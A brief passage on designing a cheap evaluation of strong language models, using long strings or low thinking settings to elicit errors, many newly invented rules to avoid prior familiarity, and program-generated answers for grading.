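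Researchers would need long strings or a low thinking setting to get enough errors from the strongest models. They would also need many newly invented rules, because a model could already be familiar with any one of them. The queries would cost little to run and mark, since a short program can produce the answer for every reading of the rule in advance.
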